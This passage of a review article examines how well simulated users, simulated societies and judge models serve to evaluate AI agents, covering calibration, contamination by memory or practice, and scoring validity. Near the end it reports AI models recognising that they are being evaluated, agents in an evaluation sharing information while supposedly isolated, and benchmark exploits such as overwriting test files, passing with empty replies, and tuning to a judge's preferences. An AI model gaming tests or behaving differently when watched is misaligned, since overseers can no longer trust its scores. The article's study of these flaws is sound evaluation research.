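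The simulation also matched some groups of people more closely than others. Among US participants, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second, so no single simulated success rate can be accurate for both. The difference in success remained after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI.

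Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points both for those in India and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, calibration improved for some groups and worsened for others.

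Defenders of simulation can question the human baseline. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40.0 percent of those with simulators. Real customers are also vague and make mistakes, but they usually know which keyboard they want. The participants had read about the keyboard in instructions, and may have made some of their mistakes because they misread or forgot them. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing a role too. Both studies therefore show that simulators differ from people acting as customers, which is good but indirect evidence about customers spending their own money.

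### Simulators that break their own instructions

A simulator can also spoil a test by failing to play the part it was given. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether the simulated user followed its instructions, regardless of whether a person would have behaved the same way. Jain and Sandhu used 375 tasks from an expanded version of τ-bench that adds telecom and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models played the customer.

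For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into about six requirements, such as not inventing information or not stopping before reaching the goal. A different model checked the requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. A simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it met every requirement. This standard is strict, since a simulator that met each of six requirements 95 percent of the time, independently, would score only about 74 percent (0.95⁶). Scores ranged from 59.9 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 86.4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

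The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent depending on who played the customer. In 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which happened 480 times in 2,618 conversations. In a telecom task, for example, one simulator opened with its name and phone number, although its instructions were to wait.

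Giving information too early lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and sometimes raised it. In successful conversations, the early information saved the agent about one tool call, so an agent can earn the same score while doing less of the work the task was meant to test. Abandoning or changing the goal was rarer (134 cases) but lowered the success rate by about 51 points.

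The grading misses some faults. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can operate a simulated phone, so a program can check what the user did. The simulated user failed to take a required action in 54 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 found nothing wrong in 23 of them. The study also ran each task only once per simulator. Even so, the 15-point range in the agent's success rate is hard to explain by chance.

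A simulator could follow all its instructions and still not sound like a person. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how human a simulated user's messages are, separately from whether anyone completes a task. It compares six simulators' messages with what people wrote in 795 real conversations, using measures of vocabulary and a judge model. The judge model ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most human-like, ahead of GPT-4o.

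GPT-4o scores 71.2 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 62.0. *MIRRORBENCH* used different conversations and measures, and the judge in its main results was Claude Sonnet 4 itself. When Hathidara and colleagues had several models judge GPT-4o's messages, its average similarity to people ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to decide which simulator is most like a person.

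### What simulators can still do

Zhou and colleagues want to keep simulators, which they consider valuable for fast, repeatable experiments. Simulators are also cheaper. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each maths-tutoring conversation with a person and about 9 cents for one with their best simulator. A developer who changes an agent every day can't recruit hundreds of people each time.

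Simulators are also useful for finding faults. If an agent breaks the airline's policy when a polite customer makes a simple request, the developer needs to fix the fault, however unrealistic the simulated customer is. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a more efficient way to look for such failures. A program saves a conversation at several points, returns to a promising point, and continues from there with a different reply from the customer.

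With a limit of 12 conversations per task, Nakash and colleagues found 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens of agent output when every conversation started from the beginning, and 16.2 when four of the 12 continued saved conversations. Developers would still have to check each failure, because some may have begun with the simulated customer. A judge model classified 28 percent of the ordinary simulator's messages as missing the intent of the task.

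Even if simulated users have not been checked against real people, a failure found with one still counts, as long as the simulated user followed its instructions. A finding that an agent can complete a task with a cooperative customer also holds. But without that check, a simulated success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the agent will succeed with people. Comparisons between agents are harder to judge, because a simulator that makes every agent look better may still rank them correctly.

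### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

A simulator that inflates every agent's score by the same amount still ranks the agents correctly. Suppose one agent succeeds 70 percent of the time with real people and another 65 percent. If the simulator adds 10 points to both, the first still leads by 5. But the second agent may be worse at asking for missing information, and so benefit more from simulated customers who volunteer everything. If the simulator adds 5 points to the first and 12 to the second, the second scores higher, 77 to 75.

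*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and *Lost in Simulation* can't show which of these happens, because the people in each study dealt with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators stayed in much the same order. That is evidence that their index ranks simulators consistently, but it doesn't show whether the simulators rank agents correctly.

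SimulatorArena directly compares simulated users with real ones. People had 909 conversations with nine models, which either tutored them in maths or helped them write a document, and rated each conversation. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the resulting conversations. In maths, the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings of the nine models was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the simulator's prompt. The plainest prompt reached 0.90, even though its simulated students wrote 88 words per message and people wrote about 16. This is the best evidence that an unrealistic simulator can still rank models well.

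The correlation for the document conversations was only 0.17 to 0.47. But people rated seven of the nine models within 0.4 points of one another on a ten-point scale, so the order of the human ratings was largely due to chance. For ratings of the finished documents, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.90. Simulators therefore seem able to separate models that differ clearly, but the document ratings provide little evidence about how well simulators separate similar ones.

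More recent evidence is less encouraging. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines sessions in which people worked with agents to build things such as apps and games. Six simulators replayed 351 of these sessions with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared this ranking with one from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

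The best simulator's ranking of nine agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the human ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tau of 0.44, or 26 pairs in agreement, even though its behaviour was closer to people's overall. The same judge model interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users, which may have made the simulated and human rankings look more alike than they should.

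Hengguang Zhou and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator and tested whether existing methods of evaluating simulators detected them. One fault made the simulated user favour a particular agent, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of the four existing methods detected it. The behavioural part of the Sim2Real index missed all ten faults, although its makers had tried it only on customer-service tasks, not on building software. A high score for realism is therefore not enough to show that a simulator treats agents fairly. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves.

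Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. They can also reuse human conversations to test new simulators, as *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does with 483 conversations from the airline and shop tasks.

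The number of human conversations limits how small a difference the check can detect. If two agents succeed about 65 percent of the time, 50 human conversations with each give a standard error of about 9.5 points for the difference between them. That is enough to catch a large reversal but not to confirm a 5-point lead. For a 5-point lead to be twice its standard error, each agent would need about 730 conversations. At SimulatorArena's prices, those would cost about $3,900 per agent with people and $66 with simulators.

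## Whether simulated worlds escape contamination

The AgentSims proposal argued that tasks in a simulated town would escape contamination because their events depend on what the other residents do. That is a good argument about the exact course of an episode. Bergemann and colleagues' program draws new price limits for each bicycle sale, and the buyer can reply in countless ways, so a model is very unlikely to have trained on the same sequence of offers. But it could still know other useful things before the sale starts:

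| What leaks | What the seller could know in advance |
|---|---|
| Scenario text | The buyer's private limit, if the test reuses a published scenario |
| Rules and known strategies | That a high opening price and small concessions tend to work |
| Published outcomes | What people did in a well-known bargaining experiment |
| Opponents' habits | That the model playing the buyer usually gives in after three refusals |
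| The scoring rule | That only the price counts, so annoying the buyer costs nothing |

Leaked scenario text can damage a test as much as a leaked answer key. Zhou and colleagues released SOTOPIA for other researchers to use, and each scenario states both characters' private goals. A model that had memorised the antique chair scenario would know, when playing the seller, that the buyer hopes to pay $80. Writing new scenarios solves this problem, much as writing new questions does for a fixed test. The other four leaks are harder to fix because they can remain even when the scenarios change.

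### Recognising a famous experiment

Researchers often give simulated societies the same games that economists and psychologists have given people. The human results are in papers and textbooks, so a model may simply reproduce them from its training data.

Researchers dispute whether contamination affects results from the naming game, in which members of a group meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. Players gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Human groups come to share one name even though nobody sees the whole group, and a 2025 study found that groups of language models do too. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might have already learned how the game usually ends. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled,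 what to do after a match and how it would turn out. Most models identified a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one name. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with odd symbols would help, since its structure would still be recognisable, and suggest inventing a new game.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original study, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not prove that a model follows a script for it. When they asked models who the opponent was, every answer assumed a single player, not a group. An agent that stuck to its first successful name would hinder group agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names. They also found that a small, stubborn minority could overturn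 an established name, which should not happen if every agent always repeated what had worked.

The reply is convincing on whether the agents recall a complete script, but it leaves open whether their individual choices come from memory. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that leakage may compromise tests that use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. In their informal trials, most models' explanations cited the published literature as the basis for their choices. A better test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered behaviour is no longer profitable.

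### SILICA's comparison with human data

Bin Tareaf (2026) built such a test, called SILICA, in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Twelve open-weight models completed 9,115 runs in five environments, each with published human results for comparison.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. In the public goods game, four players receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so contributing one point returns 1.6 to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. The bargaining environment includes the ultimatum game and the dictator game; in the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse. In the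 11–20 game, each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the other player's. The fifth environment is a naming game with 24 agents and ten names.

| Environment | Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation 20–50% of the time | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, first round | Contributions of about 50% | 8 of 11 |
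| Public goods, last round | Contributions of about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game | Average gift of 28% | 0 of 12 |
| 11–20 game | 17 is the most common request | No pass mark; Qwen3-32B came closest |
| Naming game | A shared name always emerges | 10 of 12 in most runs |
| Naming game with a stubborn minority | 21–25% of the group can overturn the name | 0 of 7 |

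Agreement with people was therefore largely limited to opening moves. Even that agreement may be superficial, because the comparison uses averages. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half its points in every run, which matches the human average but not the variation among people.

The later rounds are also evidence that the models were not simply replaying published results. One of the best-known findings about public goods games is that contributions fall over time, but only one of the 11 models reproduced this, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison.

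SILICA also includes changes that restate the same rules, such as listing the actions in a different order or presenting the history as prose. These significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and one cut a model's cooperation by 58 points. Changes to the content, such as giving the agents selfish personas, significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. A match with human data under one set of instructions may therefore disappear under another.

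### What happened when the payoffs changed

To test memory more directly, Bin Tareaf made variants of each game. Some changed only the cover story or the numbers. The most important ones made the remembered behaviour unprofitable: cooperation always paid more in the prisoner's dilemma, the naming game rewarded mismatches, the 11–20 game gave its bonus to the higher request, and a responder who rejected an ultimatum offer received 40 points.

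In the standard ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the money, although accepting would leave them better off. If the responder instead gets 40 points for rejecting, they should reject anything below 40. A model repeating the human pattern from memory would therefore respond differently from one following the incentives only when offered between about 30 and 40 points. At first, each model played both roles, and seven of the nine never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf then presented every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

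| Response when rejection began to pay 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Set its threshold at 40 | 1 |
| Raised its threshold part of the way | 2 |
| Lowered its threshold | 2 |
| Kept its threshold where it was | 3 |
| Acquired a threshold at the human level | 1 |
| Showed no clear threshold | 3 |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a remembered threshold. It rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, when refusing would have earned it 40. Most of the other failures don't look like memory, because most of these models responded poorly to incentives in general. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. People would usually reject an offer of 10, so this doesn't match the human result. R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason at length, was also the only one that got the threshold right.

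The prisoner's dilemma gives stronger evidence of a remembered pattern. People often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Three of ten models also defected in the last round, even when cooperation had the higher payoff in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds.

In the naming game, the main leak came from the experimental setup, which gave every agent the same list of names in the same order. Six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. For the five whose early moves were available, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, though they still settled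 on the same name as before. Copies of one model share preferences, so they can coordinate without having read about the game or learned anything from one another.

Bin Tareaf also counts it as a sign of robustness that the agents' tendency to form a shared name did not reverse when mismatches earned points. If the agents kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, that is at least as good a sign that they were following a script.

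A model's ability to name an experiment did not predict its behaviour in any of these tests. Barrie and Törnberg's questions therefore test what a model knows, but not whether that knowledge drives its choices. SILICA tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and its only reasoning model completed just part of the programme, so the strongest current models might follow changed payoffs much better.

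### Recognising games from screenshots

Video games raise the same problem, because the web is full of guides to them. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a Gemini model screenshots from three existing game benchmarks and asked it to name each game and describe its mechanics. The model named all the games in LMGame-Bench and ORAK and four of the six in BALROG, and it described the mechanics of every game.

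To avoid contamination, they built 12 new games, after searching the web to make sure that the names, rules and scoring events were not already there. Some are for one player and others involve competition or cooperation. The model could not name any of the new games, but it still described the mechanics of half of them. It can't have memorised these, so it must have worked them out from the picture, perhaps with help from similar games. It probably did the same for some of the older games. Naming is therefore the cleaner test of whether the model recognises a game, though a model that can name a game may still play it badly.

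A model can't have memorised maps or walkthroughs for a new game, but it can still use general knowledge, such as how platform games usually work. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a benchmark of 96 environments, each with a hidden rule that the model has to discover by experimenting. In one group of tasks, the model plays practice games against an opponent whose strategy it doesn't know, then tries to beat the same opponent. Knowing the game is not enough, because the best move depends on the opponent's strategy. The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o3, averaged over 70 percent on most of the easy environments and about 40 percent on most of the hard ones.

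### Contamination by practice

Even if no scenario has leaked, a developer can raise an agent's score by training it in similar worlds. The usual method is reinforcement learning over many episodes with a simulated user, which makes the agent more likely to repeat actions from high-scoring episodes. This is a legitimate use of simulated societies, since Zhou and colleagues presented SOTOPIA from the beginning as a place to train agents as well as test them.

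Training on similar simulated worlds can raise scores much more than leaked answers do. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a program that generated more than 20,000 tasks in over 2,000 simulated businesses, each with its own policies and database. The businesses include shops, travel agencies and telecom support desks, much like the settings of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Training on these tasks raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7 to 79.5 percent, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 30.8 to 71.8 percent. By the formula for leaked items, c(q − p), about 65 percent of the tasks would have to leak to raise the larger model's score that much, even if it got every leaked task right.

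Developers' usual checks for contamination would miss training in which an agent practised handling different requests in a similar shop. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including the airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, and looks for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This search should catch a copied customer request, but it is not designed to flag that kind of practice.

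Much of what an agent learns this way is probably real skill. An agent that has practised checking the returns policy before issuing a refund should be better at it in a shop it has never seen, which is what a company deploying it would want. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of general ability. The trained Qwen3-32B came within a point of GPT-5, which scored 80.0 percent with a different simulated user, but the trained model might not match GPT-5 at tasks it had not practised.

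Researchers can separate skill from familiarity by changing one part of the test and measuring how much of the gain remains. *LOGIGEN* reports an experiment that changed the simulated customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer during training, giving predictable replies to one agent and more varied replies to another. The agent trained on predictable replies kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the test. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's success on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the agent trained on varied replies held steady or kept improving. The main results used DeepSeek-V3.2 in both training and testing, so some of the 39-point gain may also be specific to that customer.

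A more demanding test replaces the simulated user with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that played the role of a user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Training with a model that had learned from real users' messages raised the figure to 58.1 percent, so the benefit to people depended on which simulated user the assistant trained with.

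Suh and colleagues also found a warning sign that is easier to check. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with the simulator trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-playing models. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulated user on human conversations, then used it to train an agent. This agent did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulated users that were not used in its training. This is good evidence that the agent had not just adapted to a single simulated user, though all nine could share faults that people do not have.

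Training agents with more difficult simulated users is not always enough to make them better at handling such users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tests agents with "weak" users, who are less forthcoming. On τ²-bench, the performance of small agents trained with weak users fell less when they were tested with such users, but only because they had done worse with forthcoming users to begin with. Simulated customers who volunteer too much, like those in Jain and Sandhu's study, could teach an agent that it doesn't need to ask questions, because training would reward it just as highly for asking fewer. Jain and Sandhu did not train agents to test this.

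An agent can also learn what the judge rates highly. In *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks. On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 for reaching its goals and a GPT-4 agent 5.89, a gap of 0.18 points. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of 0.96 points, though they also rated the model higher after training than before.

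Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) later made this kind of training more precise in *Sotopia-RL* by rewarding individual remarks on SOTOPIA's own seven scales, and reached a goal score of 7.17 on the hard tasks. They argue that using several scales makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them. But the reward and the test use the same scoring scheme, so the score alone cannot show how much of the improvement other judges would notice.

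Another approach is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses this method, called train-before-test, which addresses the problem that a model may lead only because it has had more exposure to the type of task. But with ordinary training examples, the ranking on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on which examples researchers choose. For a simulated society, they would also have to choose a practice partner, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that this choice would matter. Equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then reflect how well models do after training, which is of little use to someone who plans to deploy them as they are.

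### Practice without retraining

An agent can adapt to a test even if its developer never changes the model. Lin, Qian and colleagues had four models play two of their new games for ten rounds. After each round, the model studied its games and rewrote a short set of instructions for itself. The researchers then tested each model's best instructions on three altered versions of each game.

In LastStand, one of the games, the player tries to stay on a platform as its tiles fall away. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its instructions made it worse on all three altered versions. GPT-5.5 gained less on the original game, 0.54, but improved on all three altered versions. When several connected tiles fell at once, GPT-5.5's instructions raised its score by 0.42, while Opus 4.7's lowered its score by 0.27. Opus 4.7's instructions were mostly about standing still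 on a safe tile, which works when tiles fall one at a time. GPT-5.5's instructions were to move briefly and then look again.

In the other game, two copies of a model fill orders together. All four models wrote instructions that also helped on the altered versions, such as an instruction to check what a teammate is carrying before starting an order. The alterations only moved the equipment around, so advice about teamwork still applied. So whether practice appears to build skill or just familiarity depends partly on which features of the game the researchers change.

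### Published game logs

Published records of simulated episodes can become training data too. Bin Tareaf has released 8,220 transcripts from SILICA, including games with the changed payoffs. A future model could learn from them what to do when rejecting an offer earns 40 points, and then pass the test from memory. Yin and colleagues have published the code for their benchmark, so later models may also learn its hidden rules.

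Developers already train models on game records at a large scale. Lin, Qian and colleagues cite NitroGen, which learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. It scored no more than 0.12 out of 1 on any of their seven new single-player games, so records of other games helped it little. Logs from the same game would probably be more useful, because they show the layout, the opponents' habits and what earns points. None of these studies measures how much such logs raise a score. Test-makers could withhold the logs until they retire a scenario, but outsiders would then have to wait to check the results.

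### Recognising the test itself

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with real customers. As with a leaked answer, the score then no longer predicts what happens after deployment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

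*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task that a model is being tested from clues in the environment. The institute summarised real tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, then ran them in its testing scaffold. If a model identifies the test runs more easily than the original work, the scaffold probably contains clues, which new scenarios would not remove. Suspicion caused by the task itself matters less if the task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

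A new scenario can also become contaminated during a test. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had shared information.

### Which defences work

Each defence removes a different kind of advance knowledge:

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh scenarios | Memorised private goals, maps and required outcomes | Known strategies, familiar opponents and judges |
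| Hidden or varied opponents | Tactics that work on only one simulated partner | Habits that all the simulated partners share |
| Changed payoffs | Profiting from the published result | Logs of the changed version |
| New rules | Ready-made strategies | Practice in similar worlds |
| Human raters or a new judge | Appealing to one judge's preferences | Preferences that the judges share |

Simulated worlds have an advantage over fixed tests in avoiding contamination, because a program can easily generate new price limits or replace the buyer with another model. This only helps if test-makers make such changes. A social benchmark with 90 published scenarios, one standard partner and one judge can leak in most of the ways a set of exam questions can, and in some additional ways.

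The strongest defences against contamination also make results harder to compare with people. SILICA's human data come from the standard games, so they don't show how people would respond if rejecting an offer earned them 40 points. Researchers can calculate the most profitable response, but people often choose differently. An invented game has no human results until someone recruits people to play it. Test-makers who want both new rules and human results to compare against therefore have to pay for new experiments each time they change the rules.

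## Whether scores are objective and repeatable

Lin and colleagues proposed a simulated town partly because a program could record whether a resident reached its goal, without relying on anyone's opinion. A program applies the same rule every time, but people write the rule, sometimes badly, and an agent that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next.

STSS, the benchmark set in an extended version of Smallville, shows how many choices go into such a rule. When two characters have to meet, they earn full marks for doing the agreed activity together and half marks if they get the place wrong. Wang and colleagues could just as reasonably have given no marks for the wrong place. To avoid counting passers-by as party guests, they also had the program search the description of each character's action for keywords. The program always gives the same run the same score, but that score depends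 on which of several reasonable rules they chose.

### Three ways to score one episode

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who asks a travel agent's chatbot for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The chatbot looks up the booking and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

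For a state check, the test-maker lists before the run what the records should contain afterwards, such as a customer's request added to the booking and a support ticket marked as solved. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual records with this list. If they don't match, the agent fails, whatever it told the customer. Errors in state checks usually come from the list itself. If it leaves out a valid outcome, an agent that reaches that outcome fails, and if it matches the starting records, an agent can pass by doing nothing.

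A judge model receives the transcript and a question or rating scale, and returns an answer or a number. It can grade things that leave no record, such as tact. In this episode it could easily give the wrong result, because the agent confidently reports success in its last message. Judge models also have consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers, and averaging over more episodes does not remove them.

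Researchers recruit several people to rate each episode, give them the same instructions, collect their scores separately and take the average. Raters differ, so an average of two or three scores is noisy. Adding raters reduces the noise but doesn't correct an error they all make. A customer who sees only the chat would rate this conversation a success and discover the problem at check-in. Similarly, people in the τ-bench study reported success in most of the conversations that failed the state check.

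Microsoft uses a state check for the booking and the ticket, and a judge model to decide, yes or no, whether the agent said that the quiet room was subject to availability. An agent can say this in many ways, so a program that looked for fixed wording would reject good answers.

### How well judge models agree with people

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for 200 SOTOPIA episodes with the average scores of several crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). The table shows the correlation on each of SOTOPIA's seven scales.

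| Scale | Character played by a model | Character played by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| New information | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | No figure |

GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human raters when scoring goals, but a poor one for secrets and social rules. Even on goals, the human scores account for only about half the variation in GPT-4's scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The correlation for secrets may be low partly because there were few leaks for GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to agree about. The four models averaged between −0.07 and −0.14 on a scale that goes down to −10.

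A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, because a judge that scored everyone exactly two points too high would still have a correlation of 1. When GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score.

Newer judge models still often disagree with human experts. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared two models' replies to the same social situation, such as a successful founder having coffee with a former colleague whose department is being restructured. They picked the better reply or marked both as good or both as poor. Three experts produced reference labels for 152 comparisons. A single human annotator matched these labels 84 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-max matched them 43 to 45 percent of the time. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25 percent.

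The gap of about 40 points has a standard error of roughly 5, so it is not due to chance. The annotators had trained for this task, which probably helped them, and each comparison covered one reply, not a whole episode. But the judges' written explanations also matched the experts' in only 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the human annotator's. Good human labels are expensive, however. The project spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, about $7.50 per vote.

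Other studies report much better agreement, but their figures need careful reading. *Sentipolis* (2026), which simulates characters with changing emotions, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.825 between judge models and linguists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure pools all the rating scales, and the highest alpha on any single scale was 0.732. Pooling can raise alpha if the models and the linguists both give high marks on some scales and low marks on others.

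The opposite can happen when nearly every conversation is good. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tests chatbots that provide emotional support. For one system, the judge and the human raters gave identical scores to 70 percent of the sampled dialogues, with a kappa of 0.57. For another, they gave identical scores to 87 percent, but kappa was only 0.19. Kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

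Suppose a judge and a person each give top marks to 90 percent of dialogues and a lower mark to the rest. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent by chance. If they agree on 86 percent, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. *ES-MemEval* uses a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, but the effect is the same. The sample contains too few poor dialogues to show whether the judge would recognise one, so such a low kappa doesn't show that the judge is bad.

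How well a judge model agrees with people also depends on which people researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge model with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The model's scores correlated on average at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But they gave similar scores to all summaries of the same article, whichever program had written them. The program accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in the experts' scores and 1 percent in the crowdworkers', and the latter is no more than chance would produce.

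The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore consistent but useless for ranking the programs. Narayanan studied summaries, so the gap may be smaller for social episodes. Still, SOTOPIA's human scores came from crowdworkers, and a judge that agrees with them might not agree with, say, professional mediators.

Judge models do best on narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on designing software specifications, a judge model decided whether each response met a list of specific criteria. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6 percent of these decisions, and a single judge model agreed with a reviewer on 89.9 percent. Researchers can turn some social ratings into similarly narrow questions, such as whether the host told the guest what time the party starts, but this is harder when the rating concerns whether a friendship survived an argument.

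Another option is to choose tasks whose rules decide the result. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used 22 social games and found that SOTOPIA-style judge scores agreed with the actual results in 92.5 percent of comparisons between players. This is weaker evidence for judge models than it looks, because a game's transcript usually reveals who won, and the judge may have needed only to read the ending.

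### Passing marks for wrong work

State checks avoid these disagreements but have other faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They checked for task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that the scoring detects whether it succeeded. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

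τ-bench is the clearest example. In 19 of its 50 airline tasks (38 percent), the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all 19 tasks. Its score of 38 percent beat the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. Another 2 percent of the airline tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent could pass those by copying out the entire database.

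Zhu and colleagues found faults in several other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Extra text does not count against an answer, and the judge model accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
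| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Not every published score is necessarily wrong by this amount. A good agent may really have refused the 19 impossible airline requests and earned the marks, but the score alone does not show whether an agent refused them or did nothing.

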